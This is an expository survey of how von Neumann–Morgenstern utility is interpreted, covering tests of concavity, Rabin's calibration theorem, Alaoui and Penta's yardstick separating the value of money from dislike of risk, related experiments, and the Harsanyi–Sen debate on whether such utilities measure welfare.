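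Suppose her vNM utility function is concave. On the first day she could have bought 30 of each ticket and received 30 for sure, which is the average payoff of the gamble she chose. A concave function makes the sure 30 at least as good as the gamble. Since she chose the gamble, the two must be equally good, which is possible only if the function is a straight line from 0 to 60. But then she should have preferred 30 heads tickets on the second day, with an average payoff of 15, to a sure 12. She took the sure 12, so her utility function is not concave.

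A utility function that isn't concave fits the choices on both days. One such function rises by 1 per unit up to 12, by 0.1 per unit from 12 to 30, and by 2 per unit after that. The 60 heads tickets then have an average utility of 36.9, against 13.8 for a sure 30. On the second day, 12 of each gives a utility of 12, and 30 heads tickets give an average of 6.9.

Her purchases also satisfy GARP, since she could not have afforded 60 heads tickets on the second day. By Afriat's theorem, some concave function of the two ticket quantities therefore fits her purchases, but it cannot be the average of one function applied to each payoff.

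Polisson and colleagues turn this into two tests. To test for expected utility in general, the observer lists zero and every payoff the person could have received from her chosen portfolios. He then looks for utilities for the listed sums, with larger sums having higher utilities, that make each chosen portfolio at least as good as any affordable portfolio whose payoffs are all on the list. If he finds them, some continuous increasing function fits all her choices. The listed sums are enough because, roughly, he can treat any other payoff as if it were the next lower one on the list. To test for concavity, he adds a sum too large for her to afford, joins the plotted utilities with straight lines and requires that no line be steeper than the one before it. Each test involves solving a finite list of linear inequalities.

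Polisson and colleagues applied the tests to an experiment that Choi and colleagues reported in 2007, in which 93 Berkeley students each made 50 choices much like the investor's. For 47 students the two outcomes were equally likely, and for the other 46 the probabilities were 1/3 and 2/3. Few people make 50 perfectly consistent choices, so they also allowed some inconsistency. At a threshold of 0.90, a student passes if some function of the required kind ranks each of her choices at least as high as every option costing up to 90 per cent of what she spent. The table combines the two groups.

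| Threshold | Satisfies GARP | Fits expected utility | Fits expected utility with concave *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 75 of 93 | 48 of 93 | 34 of 93 |
| 0.95 | 61 of 93 | 30 of 93 | 15 of 93 |
| 1.00 | 16 of 93 | 2 of 93 | 0 of 93 |

At the 0.95 threshold, half of the students who fit expected utility did so only with a function that was not concave. That is a large share, given that textbooks often assume concavity without comment. The share whose utility really had convex stretches may be smaller, because a less restricted function always fits mistakes at least as well, and some of these students may have narrowly failed the concave test. But the tests are demanding. When Polisson and colleagues generated random choices that satisfied GARP at the same thresholds, practically none of them fit expected utility.

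An observer may want to measure how far a person's choices are from fitting a utility model. Ideally, the measure would be zero only for choices that fit exactly, and would never jump when the choices change slightly. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) proves that no such measure exists for continuous, increasing utility functions in general, because choices that fit can come arbitrarily close to choices that do not. It also shows that such a measure does exist for expected utility with a concave *u*.

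### Portfolios with everything in one place

Some data leave the question open even under expected utility. *Non-Diversified Portfolios with Subjective Expected Utility* describes three purchases by an investor who assigns probability 1/4 to the first of two states and 3/4 to the second.

| Price of 1 unit in state 1 | Price of 1 unit in state 2 | Units bought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 in state 1 |
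| 4 | 1 | 80 in state 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 in state 2 |

She bets everything on one state each time. If she is strictly risk averse, her marginal utility is lower in the state where she holds 100 units than in the state where she holds none. A further unit in the state she bets on is therefore worth buying only if it offers a better average return than a unit in the other state. In the first purchase, each unit of money buys an average payoff of 0.25 in state 1, compared with 0.19 in state 2.

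An investor who cares only about the average payoff would therefore make the same purchases. So would one who maximizes the average squared payoff, because she prefers extremes and the better extreme also has the better return. An investor with constant absolute risk aversion would too, if her index of risk aversion is below about 0.0028. These choices limit how risk averse the investor who made them can be, but they don't show whether she is risk averse at all.

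The purchases in the table rule out the square root, one of the most familiar concave functions, but not the square. The square root's slope is infinite at zero, so an investor who maximizes the expected square root will buy at least a little in every state, whatever the price. The same is true of every power between 0 and 1.

The result requires every purchase to be undiversified, and it holds the investor's beliefs fixed. In the Berkeley experiment, 51 per cent of the students put everything in one state at least once, but only 8.6 per cent did so in at least half of their choices. So most students' other choices could still carry information about the shape of *u*.

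### Small bets and large ones

Concavity also links a person's choices about small sums to her choices about large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin recounts an example that Hansson published in 1988. A person with constant absolute risk aversion is indifferent between $7 for sure and an even chance of $0 or $21. If her utility function is written as 1 − e^(−*ax*), this indifference implies that $7 has a utility of 0.38, and no sum has a utility above 1. She would therefore rather keep $7 than take a 38 per cent chance of a billion dollars.

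Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) proves a theorem that covers every concave function, so this is not peculiar to the exponential function. Suppose a person has a concave utility function for wealth and, however wealthy she is, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. We can sketch the reasoning by dividing her wealth into stretches of $110 and letting the stretch just below her current wealth be worth 1 unit of utility.

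1. By concavity, the top $100 of that stretch is worth at most 100/110 of the whole, or 10/11.
2. Since she turns down the bet, the next $110 above her current wealth is worth no more to her than the last $100 below it. So it is also worth at most 10/11.
3. The same holds at every level of wealth, so each stretch is worth at most 10/11 of the one beneath it.

Above her current wealth, successive stretches are worth at most 10/11, 100/121, and so on, so their total never exceeds 10. Below it, they are worth at least 1, 1.1, 1.21, and so on, and the first eight add up to more than 11.4. Losing eight stretches, or $880, would therefore lower her utility by more than any gain could raise it, so she must turn down an even chance of losing $880 or winning any sum, however large. Rabin's own version of this example uses a loss of $1,000.

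The argument still works without the implausible assumption that someone turns down the small bet at every level of wealth. In another of Rabin's examples, a risk-averse person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000. The example assumes nothing else about her attitude to risk above that level. At $340,000, she must still turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

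Many people would refuse the small bets and gladly take the large ones. Rabin concludes that expected utility theory cannot credibly explain why people avoid risk with such small sums. His theorem also supports the view that concavity has empirical content, since it shows that the hypothesis does not fit every pattern of choice and rules out one that seems common.

Giving up the averaging of utilities is not enough alone to avoid the problem either. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general theories that don't average utilities.

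### Wealth or winnings

Rabin's argument also assumes that a person's utility is a function of her final wealth, so that her refusals at $10,000 and $20,000 of wealth describe two different parts of one curve. Some economists reply that expected utility theory doesn't require this. Its conditions on a person's ranking of gambles don't specify what the outcomes are, so the outcomes could be winnings and losses rather than levels of wealth.

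Suppose a person's utility rises by 1 for every dollar she wins and falls by 2 for every dollar she loses. This function is concave, since it is steeper below zero than above. However wealthy she is, she turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, because the loss would lower her utility by 200 and the gain would raise it by only 110. But she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,100. Her refusals at different levels of wealth all depend on the same small part of the curve, around zero, so they can't be combined, as in Rabin's argument, to draw conclusions about larger gambles.

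On this reply, the calibrations test concavity and the final-wealth assumption together, and people's choices may refute only the final-wealth assumption. Critics object that defenders of the reply concede more than they admit, because if utility depends on winnings and losses, the same final wealth can have a different utility depending on where the person started. That is the central idea of prospect theory, a rival to expected utility theory. Rabin suspected that loss aversion, a stronger response to losses than to equal gains, was the main reason people refuse small bets.

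An observer can tell the two assumptions apart. He gives a person $1,000 and then offers her an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. On another occasion, he offers her a choice between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $900 or $1,110. Each choice leads to the same final wealth on both occasions, whichever way the coin lands, so if she ranks gambles by final wealth, she must rank the options the same way both times. If she instead values gains and losses with the function above, she refuses the first gamble because she could lose $100, but accepts the second because every outcome is a gain and the average is $1,005. No utility function for final wealth, concave or not, can represent strict preferences that differ in this way.

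## Diminishing value of money or dislike of risk

Most people would rather have a billion dollars for sure than an even chance of two billion or nothing. Suppose two observers watch someone make many choices of this kind, and agree that she follows expected utility theory and has a concave vNM utility. One says a second billion would matter less to her than the first, while the other says she dislikes risk. Alaoui and Penta's *What's in a u?* (2025) builds its account of the vNM function around a dispute like this one.

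No choice between gambles over money will settle the matter between the two observers, and they may not even disagree. The one who talks about risk may mean that she values every dollar equally and turns gambles down purely because they are risky. That contradicts his colleague, provided that "value" refers to something other than choices between gambles. Or he may mean only that the curve records which gambles she accepts, and that nobody can infer from it what money is worth to her. In that case, his colleague makes an additional claim that he declines to make.

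### Bernoulli and the 1950s

In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli explained caution about gambles by the diminishing value of money. He was trying to solve the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The player receives 2 ducats if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds one ducat to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Bernoulli proposed that the value of money grows like its logarithm, so that every doubling of a sum adds the same amount of value. The game is then worth exactly 4 ducats to a player with no other wealth. Lengwiler points out that the idea of decreasing marginal utility is therefore older than the marginalist school usually associated with it.

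By the 1940s most economists had given up this idea because they could not observe it in choices. Then von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a function with a definite curvature from choices between gambles, and economists had to decide whether it was Bernoulli's function. Friedman and Savage, writing in 1952, took it to represent only a person's attitude to risk. According to Alaoui and Penta, Friedman wanted to call it a "choice-generating function" so that nobody would confuse it with the utility of sure things. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, quotes a similar warning from Savage in 1954 against confusing it with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations".

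Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954) that economists were using the word "utility" for two quantities. Older economists had relied on people's comparisons of their own satisfactions, while von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on choices between gambles, and nothing guaranteed that the two procedures would give the same numbers. William Baumol made a related point in *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* (1958). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers have a fixed scale, but they predict how a person ranks gambles and do not measure the intensity of her pleasure. Maurice Allais, by contrast, held that the value of money received with certainty was real and measurable.

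If Ellsberg is right that there are two procedures, researchers can carry out both and compare the results. Most of the later work does this in some form.

The two observers' explanations are not the only possible ones. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, interpret the expected utility of a gamble as the probability that it outperforms another, independent gamble. Suppose a person needs to cover a bill of unknown size between 0 and 100, and thinks the chance that it is *x* or less is √*x*/10. A sure 40 covers the bill with a probability of 0.63, and an even chance of 100 or 0 covers it with a probability of 0.5, so she takes the 40. She chooses as if she were averaging square roots, but only because small bills are more likely than large ones. She cares only about covering the bill and does not dislike risk as such.

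### A yardstick good

Alaoui and Penta argue that talking about the value of money always means comparing money with something else. They therefore imagine a second good, which they call a yardstick, and ask what properties it would need for the observers' dispute to make sense. Their argument has three stages.

The first concerns sure things only. The pair (*m*, *y*) stands for an amount *m* of money together with *y* units of the yardstick. The agent must rank these pairs by *f*(*m*) + *y*, where *f* is some increasing function. If the agent is indifferent between 2,000 dollars alone and 1,000 dollars plus half a unit of the yardstick, then *f* rises by half a unit between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars. Such riskless trade-offs reveal the whole shape of *f*.

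The agent also ranks gambles over pairs, in line with expected utility theory. Its vNM utility must rank sure pairs in the same order as *f*(*m*) + *y*, so it has the form *g*(*f*(*m*) + *y*) for some increasing function *g*. At this stage *g* can have any shape.

The last stage is an assumption that Alaoui and Penta call yardstick neutrality, which requires that the amount of the yardstick the agent holds not affect how it ranks gambles over money. This rules out the square root as *g*. Suppose that the agent values money at face value, so that *f*(*m*) = *m*. With none of the yardstick, it takes a sure 40 over an even chance of 100 or 0, as in the earlier example. With 1,000 units of the yardstick, it takes the gamble, because the average of √1,000 and √1,100 (32.39) is greater than √1,040 (32.25).

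Under neutrality, adding any amount to the argument of *g* can change only its zero and unit. So *g* has constant absolute risk aversion, which makes it exponential or a straight line, and the agent's vNM utility for money is

*u*(*m*) = *g*(*f*(*m*)), where *g*(*x*) = (1 − e^(−α*x*))/α, or *g*(*x*) = *x* when α is 0.

Alaoui and Penta call α the pure-risk parameter. If α is positive the agent dislikes risk over and above what the value of money explains, and if α is negative it likes risk. The Arrow–Pratt index of absolute risk aversion splits accordingly:

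*A*ᵤ(*m*) = α*f*′(*m*) + *A*_f(*m*).

Here *A*ᵤ and *A*_f are the index calculated from *u* and from *f*, respectively. The term *A*_f comes from the diminishing value of money, and α*f*′ comes from the attitude to risk. An agent with α = 0 fits Bernoulli's description. At the other extreme, *f* is a straight line and all the risk aversion comes from α.

For any smooth *g*, the index of *u* is the sum of a part from *f* and a part from *g*, so the separation does not depend on neutrality. Neutrality only makes the part from *g* the same at every level of value.

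### Two people with the same vNM utility

Suppose Ann values *m* thousand dollars at ln *m* and has a pure-risk parameter of 2. Her vNM utility is (1 − e^(−2 ln *m*))/2, which simplifies to (1 − 1/*m*²)/2. Her index of absolute risk aversion is 3/*m*, of which 2/*m* comes from her dislike of risk and 1/*m* from the diminishing value of money. Her relative risk aversion is therefore 3 at every level of wealth.

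Bob's pure-risk parameter is 0, and he values money at (1 − 1/*m*²)/2. This gives him the same vNM utility as Ann, so they agree about every gamble over money. Both are indifferent between an even chance of 1,000 or 4,000 dollars and 1,372 dollars for sure. If Ann were neutral to pure risk, her logarithmic value of money would make the gamble worth 2,000 dollars to her.

We can tell them apart by asking how much of the yardstick they would give up for more money, with no risk involved.

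| Rise in money | Ann gives up | Bob gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.69 | 0.375 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.69 | 0.094 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.69 | 0.023 |

Ann gives up the same amount for each doubling, while Bob gives up a quarter as much for each doubling as he did for the one before. This pattern matters, rather than the size of the amounts, because Bob's amounts would all be ten times as large if he valued the yardstick a tenth as much.

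So the observers can have a real disagreement. If one attributes Ann's choices entirely to the diminishing value of money and the other entirely to dislike of risk, both are wrong.

By the theorem, choices among gambles are also enough to rule out some of the answers. If a person values every dollar alike, *f* is a straight line and her vNM utility must be exponential or linear. Given neutrality, someone who would pay less to avoid a given bet after becoming rich, as Ann and Bob both would, therefore cannot value every dollar alike. An observer who says that she does and merely dislikes risk is wrong.

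Alaoui and Penta apply the same reasoning to firms. Many firms buy insurance, although economists often infer that a firm that maximises profit must be neutral to risk because it counts every dollar equally. On their account, such a firm may dislike pure risk, in which case its utility for profit must be exponential. Firms could also insure for other reasons, such as the cost of bankruptcy, so buying insurance does not show that α is positive.

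A second inference from gambles depends on what the agent would do with arbitrarily large sums. When α is positive, *g* can never exceed 1/α, so a person who dislikes pure risk cannot have a vNM utility that grows without limit. The square root of money does grow without limit, so an agent that averages square roots is either neutral to pure risk or likes it. For example, if the value of money is ln(1 + √*m*), a pure-risk parameter of −1 gives this agent's vNM utility. But a function that matches the square root up to a trillion dollars and then levels off would fit every choice that anyone could really offer the agent, and it would permit a dislike of pure risk.

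### Finding a good that works

Alaoui and Penta look for an ordinary good that could serve as a yardstick, since the yardstick itself cannot be bought. They propose two tests, which use only choices involving money and the candidate good. The first checks whether adding the same amount of the good to two sure options ever changes which of them a person prefers. The second checks whether her ranking of gambles over money depends on how much of the good she has. If the good were days of holiday, an experimenter could ask for her certainty equivalent for a money gamble when she is sure of ten days, and again when she is sure of thirty. If the two certainty equivalents differed, days of holiday would fail the second test.

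Alaoui and Penta also suggest constructing a good for the experiment. The experimenter would give a token to some fraction of a large group of anonymous strangers, and the person could give up money of her own to increase that fraction. Since she knows nothing about the strangers, she may care as much about raising the fraction from 10 to 20 per cent as from 80 to 90. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because she might well care more about helping the last few people left out.

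If a good passes the test, trade-offs and gambles together reveal the shape of *f* and the sign of α. The size of α depends on the unit chosen for measuring value. Halving that unit doubles *f* and halves α without changing any choices.

Passing both tests is not enough to make something a good measure of the value of money. Suppose Carol would pay the same amount to avoid a given bet however rich she is, and an observer uses the dollars in her savings account to measure the value of the dollars in her current account. The savings account passes both tests, because a dollar in one account is always worth a dollar in the other and her savings don't affect which bets she accepts. But this measures money against itself, so the value of money rises in a straight line and all of Carol's risk aversion counts as dislike of risk.

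Now suppose Carol's vNM utility for *M* dollars in total and *z* days of holiday is *z* − e^(−*aM*), with *a* positive. Holidays also pass both tests. If we measure value in holidays, money has diminishing value and Carol is neutral to pure risk.

Alaoui and Penta prove that, if any suitable good exists, all the goods that pass must give *f* the same shape. Their proof requires each candidate to pass while the amounts of the other candidates also vary. The savings account fails this wider test because Carol will give up a holiday for an extra 500 dollars when her savings are low but not when they are high. An observer who never thought of testing holidays would not discover this.

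A deeper difficulty remains whichever candidates we list. The observer who believes in diminishing value can say that Ann's total value is *g*(*f*(*m*) + *y*) rather than *f*(*m*) + *y*. Ann is then neutral to risk, and each further unit of the yardstick adds less to her total value than the last. Both descriptions fit all her choices, including those that involve the yardstick. We can learn from her trade-offs how the value of money changes *in units of the yardstick*, but to learn how the value itself changes, we must also assume that each unit of the yardstick is worth as much as the one before.

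Alaoui and Penta accept something close to this, since they treat marginal utility as a comparison and let the yardstick fix the unit. Two observers who agree on a yardstick can then find out which of them is right. But an observer who rejects that yardstick has not made a mistake about any choice. Evidence other than choices could give observers a reason to agree on a yardstick, and Alaoui and Penta mention the firing rates of neurons as one possible unit of account.

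### Asking how strongly people prefer

A more direct approach is to build a riskless value function from a person's judgements of which improvements are greater, as in Alt's framework. In 1982 James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin used such judgements to define relative risk aversion, which is different from the Arrow–Pratt index of that name. A person is relatively risk averse in their sense if her vNM utility is more concave than her riskless value function. Someone who has a logarithmic value function and ranks bets by the average of that function is relatively risk neutral, even though she turns down every bet with an average payoff of zero.

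David Bell and Howard Raiffa went further in 1988, arguing that once a person has expressed outcomes in units of value, her attitude to a gamble over those units should not depend on how well off she already is. Her vNM utility would then be an exponential or linear function of value. Alaoui and Penta later reached the same form from trade-offs, without asking people how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

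These methods assume that people's judgements of strength of preference correspond to differences in value, and that their choices between gambles follow expected utility theory. The second assumption is doubtful. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, note that different ways of measuring vNM utility from gambles had given results that differed from one another about as much as they differed from riskless judgements. A gap between the riskless and vNM scales might therefore show only that the gambles had been analysed with the wrong theory.

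Their own experiment avoids some of these problems. They interviewed 50 economics students near Paris, one at a time, and dropped three who had not understood the task. The sums were in French francs, about six to the dollar, and the choices were hypothetical because the sums were too large to pay.

For the scale based on gambles, each student compared two options. One paid 5,000 francs with probability 1/3 and 2,000 otherwise, and the other paid a larger sum *t*₁ with probability 1/3 and 1,000 otherwise. The experimenters adjusted *t*₁ until the student found the options equally good. The rise from 5,000 to *t*₁ then made up for getting 1,000 instead of 2,000 in the other case. The experimenters next replaced 5,000 with *t*₁, found the sum *t*₂ that made the options equally good again, and continued up to *t*₆. Each rise makes up for the same loss at the same probability, so all six are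 equal steps of utility. This holds even if the student treats a probability of 1/3 as some other number, which is called probability weighting.

For the riskless scale, each student named a sum *s*₂ that was as great an improvement on *t*₁ as *t*₁ was on 5,000, and so on up to *s*₆. The averages were as follows.

| Steps of utility above 5,000 | Sum, from gambles | Sum, from judgements |
|---|---|---|
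| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

On both scales, later steps take more money than earlier ones, so utility is mildly concave. The first row is the same on both because the judgements reused the first step from the gambles. The two averages did not differ significantly at any of the other five steps (p-values from 0.118 to 0.211).

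That is weaker than showing that the scales are equal. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 15,000 francs at the sixth step, and tests on single students gave no significant results. The judgements also came out higher at all five steps. Taken at face value, this would mean the value of sure money diminishes slightly faster than utility in gambles, the opposite of what a dislike of risk would produce. Abdellaoui and colleagues suspect that the students gave too much weight to the two sums they started from.

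Perhaps the students also answered both kinds of question in the same way, by comparing one rise in money with another. To check this, the experimenters asked 34 of them for certainty equivalents. For a gamble with a 1/3 chance of *t*₆ and 5,000 otherwise, the average was 10,011. Under expected utility theory, this sum should equal the second step, estimated at 11,002 from the other gambles, and the difference was not significant. When the chance of *t*₆ was 2/3, the average was 13,329. This sum should equal the fourth step, estimated at 18,023, and the difference was highly significant.

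For power functions, the median estimates imply a relative risk aversion of about 0.36 for the riskless judgements, 0.12 for the certainty equivalents when the chance of the better prize was 1/3, and 1.33 when it was 2/3. If we assume expected utility theory, we have to conclude that the students clearly disliked pure risk at 2/3 but did not dislike it at all at 1/3, and no single pure-risk parameter can fit both results.

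Abdellaoui and colleagues instead assumed that everyone treated a probability of 2/3 as about 0.51 and a probability of 1/3 as 1/3, as people in earlier studies did on average. All four measurements then agreed statistically. On this analysis, one mildly concave function describes how the students valued both sure money and prizes, and much of their caution came from how they treated probabilities. This favours Bernoulli's view of the utility function but implies that the function does not explain all risk aversion. However, Abdellaoui and colleagues did not measure the students' own probability weights, so the agreement depends on using average weights from other people.

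### Money now and money later

Choices between payments at different dates offer another riskless scale without relying on judgements of strength, and they can even distinguish Ann from Bob. Suppose that both add up the value of their spending in each year, multiplying by 0.8 for every year of delay, and that each applies the pure-risk parameter to the total. Ann and Bob still agree about all gambles over this year's spending.

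Ann and Bob now choose between two dates for a prize that is certain to arrive. The fixed date is in exactly one year, and the random date is either today or in two years, with equal chances. Bob multiplies the value of the prize by 0.8 for the fixed date and by 0.82, the average of 1 and 0.64, for the random date, so he prefers the random date. Anyone with a pure-risk parameter of 0 will do the same, whatever the shape of *f*. Ann's parameter is 2. If the prize would raise her value by 1 if it came today, the fixed date scores 0.399 and the random date 0.397, so she prefers the fixed date.

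Alaoui and Penta cite many experiments in which people did not show the liking for random dates that preferences like Bob's imply. If people follow expected utility theory and discount at a constant rate, these results are evidence for a positive pure-risk parameter.

Delayed gambles are another test. When the gamble concerns spending a year from now, Ann's relative risk aversion falls from 3 to 2.6, because discounting shrinks the part that comes from her dislike of pure risk, while Bob's stays at 3. *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2011 experiment in which the passage of time did not affect utility under risk. This result seems to fit Bob better, but an experiment could easily miss a difference as small as the one between 3 and 2.6.

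Their own study compared the two scales directly. They measured utility under risk by asking for the sure sum that was as good as a gamble, and utility over time by asking for the sum today that was as good as one payment now plus another later. In Rotterdam they analysed the answers of 65 students to hypothetical questions about sums of up to €1,000, with even chances and a delay of one year. In Paris they analysed the answers of 50 students to questions about sums of up to €200, with a probability of 1/4 and a delay of six months. Each Paris student had a 1 in 20 chance of playing one of the questions about gains for real.

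In both Rotterdam and Paris, utility for gains was concave in choices about risk and nearly linear in choices about time. On the curve fitted to the pooled Paris answers about risk, the sum with half the utility of €200 is about €64, compared with about €101 on the curve for time. Students whose utility was more curved for risk did not tend to have more curved utility for time. The rank correlation for gains was 0.14 in Rotterdam and −0.04 in Paris, and neither differed significantly from zero.

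Probability weighting explained the gap for the students in 2007, but it does not explain this one, because the analysis had already allowed for it. An observer could conclude that money keeps its value and that the curvature under risk is a dislike of risk, but only if the value of a payment today does not depend on what arrives later, so that the values at the two dates can be added. The Paris answers cast some doubt on this additive model, because the students' aversion to losses depended on whether the loss or the gain came later, which the model does not allow.

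We should also expect a straight line from anyone who can save and borrow. She doesn't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives, so she can rank streams of payments by their present value, however quickly extra spending loses its value to her. To measure the value of spending over time, an experimenter would have to offer something that people must use when they receive it, such as meals or hours free of an unpleasant task.

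## Reading welfare from gambles: Harsanyi, Sen and Weymark

Whether a person's vNM utility also measures how well off she is matters most when someone wants to add up gains and losses across people. By the mid-twentieth century, most economists thought such sums had no basis. John Harsanyi opens *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by granting that criticism from Pareto's followers had defeated the naive version, which adds up satisfactions measured and compared by intuition. But he argues that we can arrive at a sum again by considering gambles.

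### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a group of people and a ranking of what is better for the group as a whole. The ranking might belong to a government planner, or to anyone who takes a moral view of the matter. He makes three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory.
2. The social ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
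3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it is at least as good in the social ranking. If someone also finds it strictly better, it is strictly better in the social ranking.

It follows that the social ranking of gambles is the ranking by a weighted sum of everyone's expected vNM utility, with positive weights.

To see why, take two people, Dan and Eve, and write (1,0) for an outcome that gives Dan a vNM utility of 1 and Eve a vNM utility of 0. One coin toss leads to (1,1) on heads and (0,0) on tails. Another leads to (1,0) on heads and (0,1) on tails. Dan's average utility is ½ on either toss, and so is Eve's. Both are indifferent, so the tosses must be equally good in the social ranking. That ranking has a vNM utility *S* of its own, by the second assumption, so

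*S*(1,1) + *S*(0,0) = *S*(1,0) + *S*(0,1).

Rearranging gives *S*(1,1) − *S*(0,1) = *S*(1,0) − *S*(0,0), so raising Dan from 0 to 1 adds the same amount to social utility whether Eve has 1 or 0.

If Eve's utility is fixed, she is indifferent between Dan getting a sure utility of ½ and Dan getting an even chance of 1 or 0. Dan is indifferent too, so the two options must also be equally good socially. The first half-unit of Dan's utility therefore adds as much to *S* as the second. The same reasoning works for other amounts and for Eve, so *S* is a weighted sum of the two utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference.

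Egalitarians can resist the argument about the two tosses by rejecting the third assumption. The first toss always leaves Dan and Eve equal and the second never does, so someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer the first even though neither Dan nor Eve does. Peter Diamond questioned the second assumption in 1967. If it is equally good to give a prize to Dan or to Eve, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to one of them, although the toss seems fairer.

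The theorem also does not determine the weights. vNM utilities have no common unit, so we can multiply all of Dan's by ten, divide his weight by ten and keep the same social ranking. Equal weights need a further assumption. Karni and Weymark (2024), for example, build on Harsanyi's theorem to characterise relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding. From here on, we assume units that make the weights equal.

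### From a sum of utilities to utilitarianism

Utilitarians hold that the better outcome is the one with the greater total welfare, where a person's welfare is how well things go for her. Greaves (2017) points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the classical utilitarians hardly defended adding up welfare across people. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects, but gave no reason to sum them rather than combine them in some other way.

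Prioritarians hold that a given gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, so they rank outcomes by adding up a concave function of each person's welfare, such as its square root.

Harsanyi seemed to have supplied the missing reason for adding welfare as it stands, since none of his three assumptions mentions addition. Paul Samuelson called his results "the resurrection for ethics of additive hedonism". Harsanyi had a second argument too, about an impartial observer who chooses for a society as if he had an equal chance of being anyone in it. If the observer follows expected utility theory, he ranks outcomes by the average of everyone's vNM utility. (John Rawls later imagined a similar choice and thought that the chooser would look only at the worst position.)

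Both arguments end with a sum or average of vNM utilities. Cibinel notes that the aggregation theorem becomes an argument for utilitarianism when we equate vNM utility with welfare, as Harsanyi did.

### One ranking, three descriptions

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had given no reason to equate von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities with welfare. Sen accepted that vNM utilities, which he called V-values, are important for predicting choices under uncertainty, but he saw no obligation to use them whenever we talk about welfare. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin's *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, the criticism became better known after John Weymark surveyed the debate in 1991. Weymark's chapter, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, puts "weighted utilitarian" in quotation marks when describing Harsanyi's results.

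The objection is consistent with the theorem. The theorem uses only one fact about Dan and Eve, how they rank gambles, and many formulas represent each person's ranking. Harsanyi gets a plain sum because he represents each ranking with the function whose average that person maximises. If welfare is some other function that ranks sure outcomes in the same order, the social ranking no longer follows a plain sum of welfare.

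Suppose that each person's welfare *w* is the square of her vNM utility *u*. She then ranks gambles by the average square root of her welfare. An even chance of welfare 16 or 0 is as good for her as a sure 4, so she is risk averse about welfare.

| Welfare of Dan and Eve | vNM utilities | Total vNM utility | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 4 | 10 |
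| 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 and 4 | 3 and 2 | 5 | 13 |

Harsanyi's ranking goes by total vNM utility, so the first three outcomes tie and the fourth ranks above them. The ranking is utilitarian if we take *u* to be welfare. But *u* is the square root of *w*, so the same ranking is prioritarian if we take *w* to be welfare, since (4,4) ties with (16,0) despite having half the total *w*.

We could equally suppose that welfare is the square root of *u*. The outcome in the first row then gives Dan a welfare of 2 and Eve 0, while the outcome in the third gives each of them about 1.41. The two outcomes still tie, even though their welfare totals are 2 and 2.83, so the ranking now favours the better off. Dan, Eve and the planner make the same choices under all three descriptions, so no gamble could give evidence for one description over another.

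The prioritarian description also requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk in welfare. Suppose that Dan's vNM utility is still √*w* but Eve is neutral to risk in welfare, with a vNM utility of *w*/4, so that both have a utility of 4 at a welfare of 16. Their utilities add up to 5 if Dan has a welfare of 16 and Eve has 4, and to 6 if they swap, so Harsanyi's ranking places the second outcome higher. A prioritarian would be indifferent, because the same two levels of welfare occur in both outcomes.

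Dietrich (2025) accepts the distinction and argues in *Welfare vs. Utility* that vNM utility combines a person's welfare with her attitude to risk in welfare. He proposes a separate measure of welfare and finds that Harsanyi's theorem then supports prioritarianism. He also argues that Harsanyi tacitly assumed that society is neutral to risk in welfare, whatever its members' attitudes, and suggests that society should adopt their average attitude instead.

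### Whether welfare has a scale of its own

Harsanyi thought Sen's objection was about words. He replied that if Sen accepted the three assumptions, he would choose the same policies as a utilitarian and merely refuse to call them utilitarian, which Harsanyi described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary conversation in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers could mean if they are not vNM utilities. The other answers that they reflect his own views about levels of welfare and the gaps between them, which he knows by introspection.

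The philosopher John Broome has defended a position closer to Harsanyi's, though he doesn't make the equation true by definition. In *Lessons from economics*, he advises philosophers not to use "utility" to mean a person's good, because this leads to mistakes. He also restates Harsanyi's theorem so that each person's ranking concerns what is better for her instead of what she prefers, and *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* does the same.

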